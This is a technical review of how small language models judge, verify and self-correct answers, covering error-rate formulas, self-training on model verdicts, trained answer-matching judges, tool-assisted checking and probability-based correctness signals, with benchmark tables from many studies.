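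TNR / (1 − TPR) > (p × d) / [(1 − p) × r]

In the example, the right-hand side is 9. The judge would have to be nine times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a correct one, but it is only five times as likely.

In this formula, accepting a wrong answer doesn't lower accuracy, because accepted answers don't change. The lenient judges in JudgeBoard would therefore do little harm when checking their own answers, though they would be poor monitors. Qwen3.5-4B lost 15.5 points, so at least 15.5 of every 100 answers must have gone from correct to wrong, and more if the model also corrected some mistakes.

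A much weaker judge is enough if the model discards each rejected attempt and starts again until the judge accepts one. In *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025) proved for a simplified reasoning task that this helps if the judge's two error rates add up to less than 1, so the judge only has to be better than guessing. With the error rates of 15% and 25% in the example, unlimited fresh attempts would raise accuracy from 80% to the judge's precision, about 93%, whereas a single revision lowered it to 76%.

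The difference is that a correct answer spoiled by a single revision stays wrong, while a rejected correct answer can come up again in a later attempt. But the theorem, like the formula for verifier gain, assumes the same chance of success at every attempt. Yu and colleagues also tested the method on models of 1 million to 16 million parameters, which they had trained with labels from a rule-based checker to solve multiplication and Sudoku problems and judge the solutions. Retrying helped as long as the models did not reject too many correct steps.

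### Wrong answers and unreadable answers

Formatting may also explain part of the loss in *SIEVE*. A scoring program usually marks a response wrong if it can't find an answer in it. If a model runs out of tokens while revising a correct answer, its missing answer can be scored the same as a reasoning error.

Chen, Qu and Wang separated the effect of formatting from that of changes to readable answers in Qwen3.5 models of 0.8 billion to 9 billion parameters and in Gemma-4-12B. Each model answered a question and then reviewed its answer up to twice. With the original prompts, Qwen3.5-4B lost 6.8 points on GSM8K, 6.5 of them because of formatting. With clearer instructions and a larger token limit, it gained 1.0 point overall, although changes to readable answers lowered its score by 0.3 points. For Qwen3.5-2B, the same improvements reduced the loss from 21.3 points to 1.7.

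This does not refute Kim's result, because Chen, Qu and Wang gave every answer the same neutral request to review the reasoning and "fix errors if needed, else keep the answer." A model that has just said its answer is wrong is probably more likely to change it. Sorting Kim's lost answers into replaced and unreadable ones would show how much of the 15.5 points came from false rejection.

Apart from formatting effects, reviewing their own answers hurt the smallest models most. In five of six tests, the models with 0.8 billion and 2 billion parameters changed 7% to 20% of their readable answers and lost 2 to 5 points. On the same benchmarks, the models with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters changed at most about 3%, so reviewing had little effect on them. The exception was TriviaQA, where Qwen3.5-4B gained 3 points from changed answers. These results cover only one model at each size, so they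 may reflect those particular models as well as their scale.

### Finding an error and repairing it

Even a judge that catches every error is of little use if the solver can't fix them. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026), which derives an equivalent formula, notes that rejecting an answer does not give the model a fact it never learned. When the model lacks the fact it needs, r is close to zero, and catching more errors barely changes the final score.

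Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026), in *More Yap Less Meaning*, tested how well models repair wrong answers when they don't have to detect the errors themselves. They took questions that models of 1.5 billion to 8 billion parameters had answered wrongly and showed each model its own reasoning and the correct answer. The model then wrote a hint that did not reveal the answer, and tried the question again with the hint. Accuracy rose by an average of only 4.4 points. Longer hints were associated with smaller gains, and many were too general or contradicted themselves.

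The gain from the hints may be even smaller. The models retried only questions they had got wrong, so accuracy could not fall, and a second attempt without a hint would probably have corrected some of those answers by chance. However, small models might still be able to use feedback, because a model that fails to write a useful hint may be able to follow one.

Better checking methods have also brought modest improvements. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), models wrote questions about individual facts and calculations in a solution, then answered them without seeing the solution. This raised the share of wrong answers they caught from 55% to 59% without increasing false rejections, and improved self-correction in six of eight models. Kang (2026) reports in *T1* that tools can also make small judges more accurate. The solver still has to correct the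 errors the judges find.

### Replacing the self-check with an outside judge

Lu and colleagues found that models tend to accept their own mistakes. Using a different judge avoids this tendency, but it did not reliably solve the problem in *SIEVE*. Kim used the same prompt throughout and found that Gemini 3 Flash Preview rejected none of one solver's correct GSM8K answers at the first check but 14.4% of another's. It also accepted up to 89.5% of the wrong answers from a Gemma model.

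That last percentage may be based on few answers. Even the older Gemma 3 4B solves about 89% of GSM8K, which leaves few mistakes to judge, and accepting 17 of 19 mistakes would give 89.5%. Still, the range of false rejection rates is further evidence that error rates measured with one solver may not apply to another.

When a stronger reviewer helps, it may be because it solves the question again. Ning, Li and Yu (2026) separated this effect from the effect of seeing another model's draft. On multiple-choice tests, most of the improvement was consistent with the stronger model solving the question again. Sending the question directly to that model could work better than asking it to revise a weak draft.

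Some 2026 commercial models still have difficulty selecting a correct answer from among their own. In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, Jain had GPT-5.4-mini write eight solutions to each of 86 competition problems. At least one was correct for 54.7% of the problems, but the model chose a correct one for only 41.9%. A stronger judge from another model family raised the score by 3.5 points, and a weaker one lowered it by 2.3. These changes amount to three problems and two, so the comparison between judges is only suggestive.

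### Training on self-made labels

A model's verdicts can also serve as training labels. The model writes several answers, judges them and learns to favour the ones it accepted. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with the same training on true labels, using knights-and-knaves puzzles. In these puzzles, each person either always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver has to work out which from their statements. Every puzzle has one solution, which a program can check.

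For each training puzzle, which had two or three people, the model wrote eight solutions and judged each one 16 times. In the standard set-up, a solution counted as good if at least 60% of the verdicts were favourable and as bad if at most 40% were. Qi and colleagues discarded the rest and paired good solutions with bad ones for the same puzzle. They then trained the model with direct preference optimization, which minimises

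−log σ(β × [log(π(good) / π₀(good)) − log(π(bad) / π₀(bad))])

Here π is the probability that the model being trained gives a solution, π₀ is the probability that the original model gives it, and β is a constant that controls how closely the trained model stays to the original. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the "good" solution becomes more likely relative to the "bad" one, even if the judge labelled them the wrong way round.

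In a second version, the model also critiqued and revised each rejected solution for up to four rounds. A rejected solution and its accepted revision formed a training pair. The table shows accuracy in percent on new puzzles with two to eight people. The last column gives results for training on true labels without revision.

| Model | Untrained | Own verdicts | Own verdicts with revision | True labels |
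|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 7.8 | 8.4 | 7.8 | 12.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31.0 | 40.7 | 42.2 | 46.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.3 | 19.4 | 19.4 | 30.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5 | 51.1 | 52.8 | 53.6 |

Qwen2.5-7B gained 2.1 points from training on its own verdicts and 13.3 from training on true labels. Gains of a point or two need careful testing because scores can vary that much between runs without any training. In *Phantom Gains* (2026), an untrained model answered the same 200 problems twice. On the second run, 9 answers went from right to wrong and 6 from wrong to right, a net drop of 1.5 points. Qi and colleagues averaged four runs, which reduces this kind of noise.

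For the Gemma models, the "own verdicts" column shows the result from the best of four cut-offs for calling a solution good. With the other three, Gemma 3 1B scored 5.6% to 6.5%, worse than with no training. Someone without labels would not have known which cut-off to choose.

When Gemma 3 12B could revise its solutions, it came within a point of the result with true labels. True labels improved this model by only 6.1 points, so the gap to close was small. The comparison also changes both the labels and the solutions used for training. Revision may have produced more useful examples, which could make up for some incorrect labels.

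Revision helped on these puzzles partly because the models started with many errors. In a sample of 100 puzzles, one round of revision by Gemma 3 4B corrected 27 of 41 wrong solutions and made 12 of 59 correct ones wrong, raising the number correct from 59 to 74. At the same rates, a model that started at 90% correct would lose about 12 points. Revising in the same way can therefore lower scores on a test like GSM8K, where most first answers are already correct.

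### Why rejecting correct answers starves the loop

Qi and colleagues also tested the two smaller Gemma models as judges of 50 correct and 50 wrong puzzle solutions. Recall here is the true positive rate.

| Judge | Correct accepted | Wrong accepted | Accuracy | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, untrained | 16 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 51% | 32% |
| Gemma 3 1B, after one round | 18 of 50 | 11 of 50 | 57% | 36% |
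| Gemma 3 4B, untrained | 26 of 50 | 21 of 50 | 55% | 52% |
| Gemma 3 4B, after one round | 31 of 50 | 9 of 50 | 72% | 62% |

The untrained judges had similar accuracy, but the larger one accepted many more of the correct solutions. This matters because a useful training pair needs a correct solution that the judge accepts. If only one of the eight solutions to a hard puzzle is correct and the judge rejects it, the model can't learn the right answer from that puzzle.

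Low recall also makes the judge reverse more preferences, which offset the correct ones in training. Suppose the judge labels one correct and one wrong solution, and its errors on them are independent. It labels both correctly with probability TPR × TNR and reverses them with probability (1 − TPR) × (1 − TNR). For Gemma 3 1B, these probabilities are 22% and 20%, so the model would learn the wrong preference almost as often as the right one. For Gemma 3 4B, they are 30% and 20%, which leaves a clearer signal.

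Although Gemma 3 4B judged answers much more accurately after one round of training on its own verdicts, further rounds raised its solving accuracy only slightly, from 40.7% to 43.3% in the second round and 44.1% in the third. The share of puzzles it solved at least once in 32 attempts stayed at about 78% throughout. Training mostly made the model more likely to give answers it could already find. When the second round used true labels instead of the model's own verdicts, solving accuracy reached 53.2%.

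Mistakes that the judge accepts are particularly hard to remove. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) models a loop in which training gradually removes the errors a judge detects. The errors it misses remain unless the model happens to fix them while learning from the others, and using these missed errors as training labels reinforces them. *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* (2026) tested an answer key written to differ from the model on the belief under study. Even this key shared one of the model's natural errors on 5% to 34% of tasks.

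The gains were also smaller outside the puzzles. Qi and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B on 20,000 examples from OpenThoughts3, a collection of mathematical and scientific problems that includes proofs. Its score on MATH-500, a selection of competition problems, rose from 75.8% to 77.4%, while its GSM8K score barely changed. Yet the model seemed to judge mathematics better than puzzles. Its verdicts on 60 MATH solutions agreed with those of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the correct answers, 81% to 89% of the time depending on the prompt, compared with 53% to 60% for the puzzles. Judging one set of problems more accurately therefore does not guarantee larger gains from training, especially when the solver has less room to improve or the training problems are harder to judge.

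### Training a model to judge with true labels

Training a model to judge answers can make it better at solving problems when the labels are accurate. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes training Qwen2.5 models only to judge their own solutions to mathematics problems. The problems came from DAPO-Math-17K, which includes reference answers. A program labelled each solution correct or wrong by comparing it with the reference answer, and the model earned a reward when its verdict matched the label. The model did not see the reference answer while judging, but its training depended on thousands of known answers.

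They compared these models with others trained to solve the problems, using the same number of training steps. The table shows average solving accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, average solution length in tokens, and accuracy at judging another model's solutions.

| Model | Training | Solving | Tokens | Judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | To solve | 20.2% | 1,604 | 46.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | To judge | 21.7% | 1,227 | 62.3% |
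| Qwen2.5-3B | To solve | 28.5% | 3,273 | 55.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | To judge | 29.5% | 1,936 | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | To solve | 38.9% | 4,458 | 68.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | To judge | 38.4% | 1,152 | 69.5% |

Models trained only as judges solved problems about as well as models trained as solvers, and used fewer tokens. The solving column does not show how much either group improved over the untrained models. A separate test compared the 1.5-billion-parameter model before and after training to judge, using a majority vote over its sampled answers. Training raised its score from 52.2% to 55.2% on MATH-500 and from 22.4% to 25.8% on OlympiadBench, but left it unchanged on the 2025 AIME competition problems.

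The training also made the model's verdicts more useful. Before training, adding the model's verdicts to the majority vote changed the vote's score by at most 0.2 points on three benchmarks and lowered it by 3.6 points on the fourth. After training, adding them raised the score on three of the four benchmarks, by 1.2 to 3.4 points. Alternating between training to solve problems and training to judge answers beat training only to solve problems at all three model sizes, by an average of 0.9 to 2.5 points.

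These results are consistent with those of Qi and colleagues, whose models also learned much more from true labels than from their own verdicts. Chen, Wang and colleagues tested only mathematics and models of up to 7 billion parameters. Someone with reference answers in one subject could use them to train a small judge, but the judge's usefulness in a subject without reference answers would depend on how well its skill transfers.

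## Tests of small judges trained once and used on new tasks

Someone with answer keys in many subjects could train one small judge on all of them, then use it on a task that has no training data of its own. Whether this works depends on what is new about the task, which may be the questions, the subject, the solver or the form of the answers. Most judges built this way compare an answer with a reference, so someone still has to supply a correct answer to every question in the new task.

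### Training a judge to compare answers

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *xVerify*, trained judges to decide whether the final answer in a long response matches the answer key. They first had 19 models answer questions from 24 benchmarks, using prompts that varied in whether they included worked examples, asked for reasoning or fixed the answer format. This produced 191,600 responses to multiple-choice, mathematics, short-answer and classification questions.

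The training data came from 17 of the benchmarks and 15 of the solvers. The held-out set came from the other seven benchmarks and included responses from all 19 solvers, four of which were left out of the training data.

GPT-4o then marked every selected response twice, with a different prompt each time. For the training data, people checked the harder mathematics and the responses on which the two verdicts disagreed. They checked every response in the test data.

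Chen and colleagues also varied these examples so that the judges would not depend on one format. They changed option letters to numerals, added irrelevant options, rewrote mathematical answers in equivalent forms and reworded the sentence that states the final answer. With these variants, the training set had 43,204 examples. They fine-tuned 14 models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, for one pass through the data.

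The table compares some of these judges with GPT-4o and CompassJudger-1-7B, an earlier judge not built specifically for marking answers right or wrong. The figures are percentages. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the true positive rate.

| Judge | Accuracy, familiar benchmarks | Accuracy, held-out benchmarks | F1, held-out mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify-0.5B | 96.9 | 95.5 | 80.0 |
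| xVerify-3B | 97.3 | 96.2 | 86.2 |
| xVerify-7B | 97.5 | 96.4 | 87.9 |
| xVerify-14B | 97.2 | 96.7 | 90.2 |
| GPT-4o | 96.4 | 96.2 | 87.9 |
| CompassJudger-1-7B | 66.0 | 67.5 | 38.3 |

The trained judges lost little accuracy on new benchmarks, and even the smallest came within a point of GPT-4o. But these benchmarks had the same four types of question as the training data, so the results cover new questions and a few new solvers, not new kinds of answer.

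Mathematics was harder for the smallest judge, xVerify-0.5B, than its overall score suggests. Its accuracy on the held-out mathematics was 92%, but the published accuracies and F1 scores together imply that only about a fifth of those answers were correct, so always replying "wrong" would have scored about 79%. The same figures imply that it rejected between a fifth and a quarter of the correct answers. A larger judge is probably worth the extra computation when the answers are formulas.

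### New subjects

*VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested the xVerify judges on university-level and competition questions in four subjects. QwQ-32B wrote all the solutions, which averaged about 4,500 tokens. It is one of the four solvers missing from xVerify's training data. Experts marked whether each solution agreed with the reference answer. The judges saw the question, the reference answer and the whole solution.

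The table shows accuracy in percent. Qwen3-14B could write up to about 4,000 tokens, while the other judges had a limit of 8.

| Judge | Mathematics | Chemistry | Biology | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify-0.5B | 79.6 | 94.8 | 86.8 | 92.5 |
| xVerify-9B | 83.0 | 96.3 | 90.0 | 93.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.2 | 89.5 | 68.7 | 86.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 81.0 | 85.6 | 61.5 | 95.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, reasoning | 85.4 | 92.6 | 84.3 | 97.0 |

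The training transferred well to chemistry and biology, where xVerify-0.5B beat a general model 64 times its size. These subjects were not entirely new to it, because the benchmarks used to build xVerify included GPQA, which covers both. Li and colleagues also gave every judge xVerify's prompt, which may have favoured the xVerify models. The biology results are less precise than the rest, because most of the published percentages fit a set of about 250 answers rather than the roughly 1,000 the paper describes.

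Qwen3-14B, which had no special training as a judge, matched the trained judge xVerify-9B in overall accuracy (91.1% and 91.0%). A user with enough computing power could therefore let a recent general model reason at length instead of training a judge. The trained judge's main advantage here is that it needs only a few tokens.

In mathematics, the xVerify judges again rejected many correct answers, accepting only 54% to 65% of them, while Qwen2.5-7B accepted 92% when limited to a short verdict. Which xVerify model did best is unclear, because the paper gives the same recall figures for the smallest judge in one table and the largest in another. Li and colleagues suggest filtering answers with a general model first and a trained judge second. This would remove more wrong answers, but it could not accept more correct answers than the trained judge alone, because each answer would have to pass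 both judges.

### New forms of answer and new instructions

Some answers are hard to mark even with an answer key. For example, if a question asks for an expression in its simplest form, an equivalent but unsimplified expression is wrong. When the key lists several acceptable answers, giving any one of them is enough. In *CompassVerifier*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a test called VerifierBench from such cases and trained judges to handle them.

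Liu and colleagues collected more than 1.3 million responses from over 50 models. Three Qwen2.5 models marked each response, and the team discarded those on which all three agreed. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, then marked the rest several times with different prompts. The responses on which its verdicts agreed became training data. People labelled the others, and most of the useful cases among these went into the test.

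Liu and colleagues expanded the training data with equivalent versions of formulas, examples based on common judging errors, and reworded instructions. Adding only the formula versions raised the 7-billion-parameter judge's accuracy from 84.0% to 86.7%, and adding the error examples as well raised it to 87.5%. The table shows accuracy on VerifierBench in percent.

| Judge | Mathematics | General reasoning | Knowledge | Science |
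|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompassVerifier-3B | 76.3 | 88.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| CompassVerifier-7B | 79.4 | 89.9 | 92.8 | 87.9 |
| xVerify-0.5B | 61.7 | 84.0 | 87.1 | 86.3 |
| xVerify-8B | 64.3 | 84.3 | 86.1 | 88.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.0 | 58.9 | 55.8 | 64.0 |
| GPT-4o | 63.9 | 78.7 | 79.8 | 83.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 66.6 | 85.4 | 84.0 | 88.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.4 | 81.5 | 80.6 | 84.7 |

CompassVerifier-3B beat GPT-4.1 in every domain except science. Its lead may be smaller in ordinary use, because the test and its training data came from the same collection of responses. The test also consists largely of cases on which the Qwen2.5 models and DeepSeek-V3 disagreed. This puts those models at a disadvantage, and it makes the test unrepresentative of ordinary answers, so xVerify's 62% to 64% in mathematics isn't an estimate of its usual accuracy there. The result shows that a judge trained on many benchmarks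 can still misjudge answers in unusual forms. Answers that list several items in order were particularly difficult, and none of the comparison models of similar size reached an F1 of 40% on them.

Liu and colleagues also tested the judges on the hard part of *VerifyBench* (2025), a different benchmark from the one of the same name by Li and colleagues. The benchmark's own results show that small judges do poorly even with a reference answer. CompassVerifier-3B scored 87.4% on the hard part, ahead of xVerify-8B at 83.2% and DeepSeek-V3 at 81.8%. These scores are better evidence of transfer than the results on VerifierBench, because another team chose the questions and labels.

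For those scores, xVerify used its training prompt. When Liu and colleagues switched to the benchmark's prompt, xVerify stopped giving usable verdicts. The CompassVerifier models stayed above 86%, probably because they were trained with varied instructions. Anyone who adopts a trained judge should therefore keep its original prompt, or at least check that it still replies in the expected format after a change.

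### Judging without a key: T1

A judge that has no reference must check the facts and calculations itself. Kang (ICLR 2026) found that small models struggle with this even after learning from a larger judge. In a simple demonstration, Llama-3.2-1B judged whether sums of three to ten three-digit numbers were correct. Half of the totals were wrong, by up to 5%. The model's accuracy fell sharply as the sums grew longer, while a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy stayed stable. When the smaller model wrote a short program to do the sum, most of the decline disappeared.

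T1 applies this idea to whole solutions in two stages. In the first, the small model writes Python code that tests the solution, and a computer runs it. The model makes four attempts, and a solution survives if at least one of the programs passes it. In the second stage, a small judge scores the surviving solutions. For a question x, the system picks the solution y with the highest value of

f(x, y) × r(x, y)

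where f is 1 if the solution passes the tool check and 0 if it fails, and r is the judge's score. In the experiments, T1 also added together the scores of solutions that reached the same final answer.

Kang trained the small models to imitate larger ones (distillation), using examples of written verdicts and checking programs from GPT-4o mini. A second type of judge, which scores each step of a solution, learned from a 7-billion-parameter model. T1 needs no answer key when it judges. But its training problems, about 7,500 each for GSM8K and MATH, came from the same benchmarks as the test problems, so its results don't show how well it would work on a new task.

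The table shows how often Llama-3.2-1B got MATH-500 problems right when each method chose among 64 of its solutions. Its accuracy with a single attempt was 27.0%.

| Method of choosing | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 45.8% |
| Distilled judge, written verdicts | 45.4% |
| The same judge in two stages, no tool | 46.0% |
| Tool check, then written verdicts | 50.6% |
| Distilled judge, step scores | 47.4% |
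| Tool check alone | 52.4% |
| Tool check, then step scores | 53.2% |

With distillation alone, the written-verdict judge did no better than a majority vote. Adding a second stage without a tool barely helped, so the gain must have come from running the programs rather than from checking twice. The tool check also did better alone than when followed by written verdicts, so the small judge added little on these problems.

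The tool had a clearer effect on individual verdicts. With it, the written-verdict judge's precision rose from 62% to 77%, while its true positive rate fell from 78% to 74%. These figures imply that the share of wrong solutions it accepted fell from about 18% to 8%. In one case, the judge had approved a solution that gave 37 × 2 as 374, and the program caught the error.

Kang explains the benefit with a simplified model of memory. Suppose a judge must decide whether a + b = c for numbers a and b below M. There are roughly M choices for a, M for b and 2M for c, so the information needed to store every case grows as M³. A judge with a calculator doesn't need to store any of these cases. Kang's model overstates how much a judge without a calculator must store, since it could learn the rule for addition, but the demonstration suggests that very small models don't apply that rule reliably.

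The checking programs also make mistakes. Some compare formulas only as written, so they report that two equivalent formulas differ and remove a correct solution before it reaches the judge. The tool improved results in algebra and number theory but worsened them in geometry, and it did not help with the hardest problems.

For questions about health, economics and history, T1 replaces the program with a search for three Wikipedia summaries, and the small model checks the solution's claims against them. This improved results less consistently than in mathematics because the search sometimes returned poor documents. Gains were larger when GPT-4o wrote a document for each question instead, but it is hard to count this as judging without a reference, because that document may contain the answer.

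### How trained judges age

A trained judge learns from the solvers available at the time, and later solvers may make different mistakes. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect by sorting solvers into a weaker, mostly older group and a stronger, mostly newer one. The weaker solvers, including Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2-7B, solved 17% to 26% of a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems, while the stronger ones, including Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.3-70B, solved 42% to 50%.

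The judges saw a question and two answers from the same solver, one right and one wrong, and had to pick the right one without a reference answer. Singh and colleagues counted a judgement as correct only if the judge picked the right answer with the answers shown in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. They trained the judges on about 70,000 labelled pairs using three methods, including direct preference optimization, which Qi and colleagues used for self-training. The table shows the results of direct preference optimization on new questions, in percent. Mistral-24B is larger than the other small judges considered here.

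| Judge | Solvers in the test | Untrained | Trained on weaker solvers | Same judge, trained further on stronger ones | Trained only on stronger solvers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Weaker | 30.8 | 39.4 | 40.1 | 39.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Stronger | 27.8 | 33.9 | 37.2 | 40.9 |
| Ministral-8B | Weaker | 33.8 | 56.4 | 55.3 | 57.2 |
| Ministral-8B | Stronger | 29.1 | 54.9 | 54.8 | 59.2 |
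| Mistral-24B | Weaker | 40.8 | 68.6 | 66.8 | 66.3 |
| Mistral-24B | Stronger | 38.0 | 65.4 | 66.1 | 69.7 |

Judges trained on weaker solvers' answers were less accurate on stronger solvers' answers. Untrained judges showed a similar drop of 3 to 5 points, so much of the decline seems to occur because stronger solvers' errors are harder to detect, which Zhou and colleagues also observed. Singh and colleagues instead treat the decline as a failure to keep up with new models.

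Retraining gives a better measure of ageing because it compares two judges on the same answers. Training on the stronger solvers instead of the weaker ones raised accuracy on the stronger solvers' answers by 4 to 7 points. On the weaker solvers' answers, the two 8-billion-parameter judges did slightly better and Mistral-24B lost about 2 points. An operator can therefore probably use a retrained judge for both old and new solvers.

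In Singh and colleagues' tests on the stronger solvers, further training of an existing judge added 3.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, nothing for Ministral-8B and 0.7 for Mistral-24B, which left all three about 4 points behind the judges trained only on those solvers. These scores don't support the paper's conclusion that further training largely removes the benefit of training a new judge. The further training ran for about 1,000 steps, compared with 2,800 for a full run, so a longer update might close more of the gap.

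Judges were also less accurate on unseen questions, scoring 3 to 9 points lower than on new answers to questions from their training data. Untrained judges' scores on the two sets were within 2 points of each other, so the unseen questions were not much harder, and the trained judges must have remembered something about the questions they had trained on. Most of the improvement from training still carried over to unseen questions. For judges trained and tested on weaker solvers, training raised Ministral-8B's accuracy by 27 points on familiar questions and 23 on unseen ones, and the other two judges also kept at least three quarters of their gains.

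The training method can matter more than the age of the data. When Singh and colleagues combined preference optimization with ordinary fine-tuning on correct judgements, Llama-3.1-8B scored 55.3% on answers from the stronger solvers after training only on answers from the weaker ones. With preference optimization alone, it scored 40.9%, even after training on answers from the stronger solvers.

The effects of ageing were smaller on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from 14 fields including law, history and physics. With preference optimization, retraining on stronger solvers gained 2 to 3 points there. But the judges trained on questions from the same benchmark, so this is weak evidence of how well they would judge a subject they had never seen. A direct test would be to train a small reference-free judge in some of these fields and measure its accuracy in the others.

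## Signals read from a model's probabilities and internal states

A judge's one-word verdict leaves out most of what the model computed to produce it. At each position in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. It calculates these probabilities from hidden states, which are long lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. Anyone who runs an open model can record both the probabilities and the hidden states. Researchers have used them to score answers without making the judge generate text, which saves computation and sometimes avoids the need for labels.

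### A second model's surprise

In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana had a second model read the question and the solver's answer once, and measured how improbable it found the answer. They call the score cross-model perplexity:

perplexity = exp[−(1/T) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T)]

T is the number of tokens in the answer, and p_t is the probability the second model assigned to token t, given the question and the earlier tokens. Suppose an answer has two tokens, with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02. Their product is 0.01, their geometric mean is 0.1, and the perplexity is 1/0.1 = 10. If both tokens had a probability of 0.5, the perplexity would be 2. High perplexity means the second model would probably have answered differently, so Gorbett and Jana treat the answer as a likely error.

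They also tested cross-model entropy, which measures how uncertain the second model is at each position, whichever token the solver wrote there:

entropy = −(1/T) × Σ_t Σ_v p_t(v) × log p_t(v)

Here v ranges over every token in the vocabulary. In one of their examples, the question is what year the United States entered the Second World War, and the solver answers 1942. A judge that gives 98% to 1941 and 2% to 1942 clearly disagrees. If the year is one token, its perplexity is 50 and its entropy is only 0.1. An uncertain judge that spreads its probability evenly over 50 years, including 1942, also has a perplexity of 50, but its entropy is 3.9.

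The seven models came from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Gemma 3, Mistral and OLMo 3 families and had between 270 million and 8 billion parameters, so every judge was small. Gorbett and Jana formed 14 or 15 pairs for each set of questions and used the answer keys only to calculate AUROC. The table gives the averages. MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and one version of TriviaQA includes a passage to read.

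| Questions | Solver's own entropy | Solver's own perplexity | Cross-model perplexity | Cross-model entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.595 | 0.607 | 0.727 | 0.625 |
| GSM8K | 0.584 | 0.533 | 0.623 | 0.621 |
| TriviaQA, with passage | 0.732 | 0.658 | 0.656 | 0.743 |
| TriviaQA, no passage | 0.779 | 0.687 | 0.750 | 0.738 |

Cross-model perplexity helped most on MMLU, where some solvers were confidently wrong. OLMo-3-7B's own entropy was no better than guessing there (0.503), but the score for Qwen2.5-7B's perplexity on the same answers was 0.896. Gorbett and Jana suggest that models from different families make different confident mistakes. This is consistent with Lu and colleagues' finding that judges accept more errors from solvers similar to themselves.

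The advantage on MMLU is of limited use because each answer is a single letter, and a judge already has its own preferred letter after reading the question. Checking whether that letter matches the answer did about as well as perplexity (0.756 against 0.749 for pairs in which the judge was at least 5 points more accurate). On GSM8K, having the judge solve the problem and compare answers reached 0.898, against 0.623 for perplexity, but this requires writing out a solution.

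The four GSM8K pairs that Gorbett and Jana highlight scored between 0.65 and 0.70. The average is lower partly because Gemma-3-270M solved only 5% of the problems, which left almost no correct answers to distinguish. Without that solver, the average is about 0.66. Scoring only the final number lowered the average over eight pairs from 0.663 to 0.618, even though most tokens in a long solution have nothing to do with the mistake and may make it harder to detect. A model probably doesn't assign a very low probability to a wrong number when the preceding text argues for it consistently.

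### When surprise misleads

On TriviaQA, the solver's own entropy was often as good a signal of correctness as any from a second model. The worst pair was Qwen2.5-7B judging Mistral-7B on the version with passages, with an AUROC of 0.42. This is below chance (0.5), so the judge tended to assign lower probability to correct answers than to wrong ones.

Gorbett and Jana explain this result by the two models' similar accuracy, since a judge with the same gaps in its knowledge won't assign a low probability to the solver's mistakes. Shared gaps could reduce AUROC to 0.5, but they don't easily explain a lower figure. Mistral's own perplexity had an even lower AUROC on these answers, 0.30, while its entropy reached 0.85. The cause may therefore be the form of the answers, perhaps their phrasing or the eight-token limit.

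Rewording an answer can change its perplexity without changing whether it is right. For example, a judge that assigns a high probability to "Rothbard" may assign a low one to "Murray", the first word of "Murray Newton Rothbard". Gorbett and Jana acknowledge this problem and consider entropy less sensitive to it.

They also didn't test any judge that was less accurate than its solver. In the four pairs where the two models' accuracy differed by no more than about one point, cross-model perplexity scored between 0.42 and 0.60, and the solver's own entropy did better every time. There is therefore little reason to expect this method to work when a small judge monitors a stronger solver.

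### Asking for the probability that an answer is true

P(True), the method that Kadavath and colleagues introduced, asks the judge directly. The prompt shows a question and a proposed answer and tells the model to reply only "True" or "False". Instead of waiting for the reply, a program reads how strongly the model favours each word:

P(True) = σ(ℓ_True − ℓ_False), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The two ℓ terms are the model's raw scores for the words. If "True" scores 2 points higher than "False", P(True) is 0.88.

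Yeom, Sok and colleagues used this version in *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, released in October 2026. They had ten open models with 3 billion to 14 billion parameters judge their own answers. They separately varied the language of the question, the language requested for the answer and the language of the judging instruction among English, French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Hindi. The questions came from TriviaQA, a translated MMLU, and a new set about the history, geography, culture and celebrities associated with each language. In total, they collected about 1 million answers and 6.2 million scores.

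P(True) ranked answers fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.82 on TriviaQA, 0.80 on the new questions and 0.69 on the translated MMLU. But its scores were poor estimates of the chance that an answer was correct. Yeom and colleagues sorted the answers into 15 bins by score and compared each bin's average score with its share of correct answers. If a bin's average score is 0.9 and 60% of its answers are correct, the gap is 0.3. The average gap, called the expected calibration error, was between 0.27 and 0.37.

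Changing the language of the judging instruction affected these values more than the ranking. Average AUROC differed by at most 0.02 between languages, while calibration error differed by up to 0.04. The answers and their labels stayed the same, so the differences must come from the instruction. Individual scores sometimes changed much more. For example, one correct French answer received 1.00 under English or French instructions and less than 0.001 under Chinese or Hindi ones. The words "True" and "False" remained in English throughout, which may have contributed to the differences.

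When the answer was in the same language as the question or the judging instruction, AUROC rose by about 0.02 to 0.03 on TriviaQA and the new questions, but calibration did not improve.

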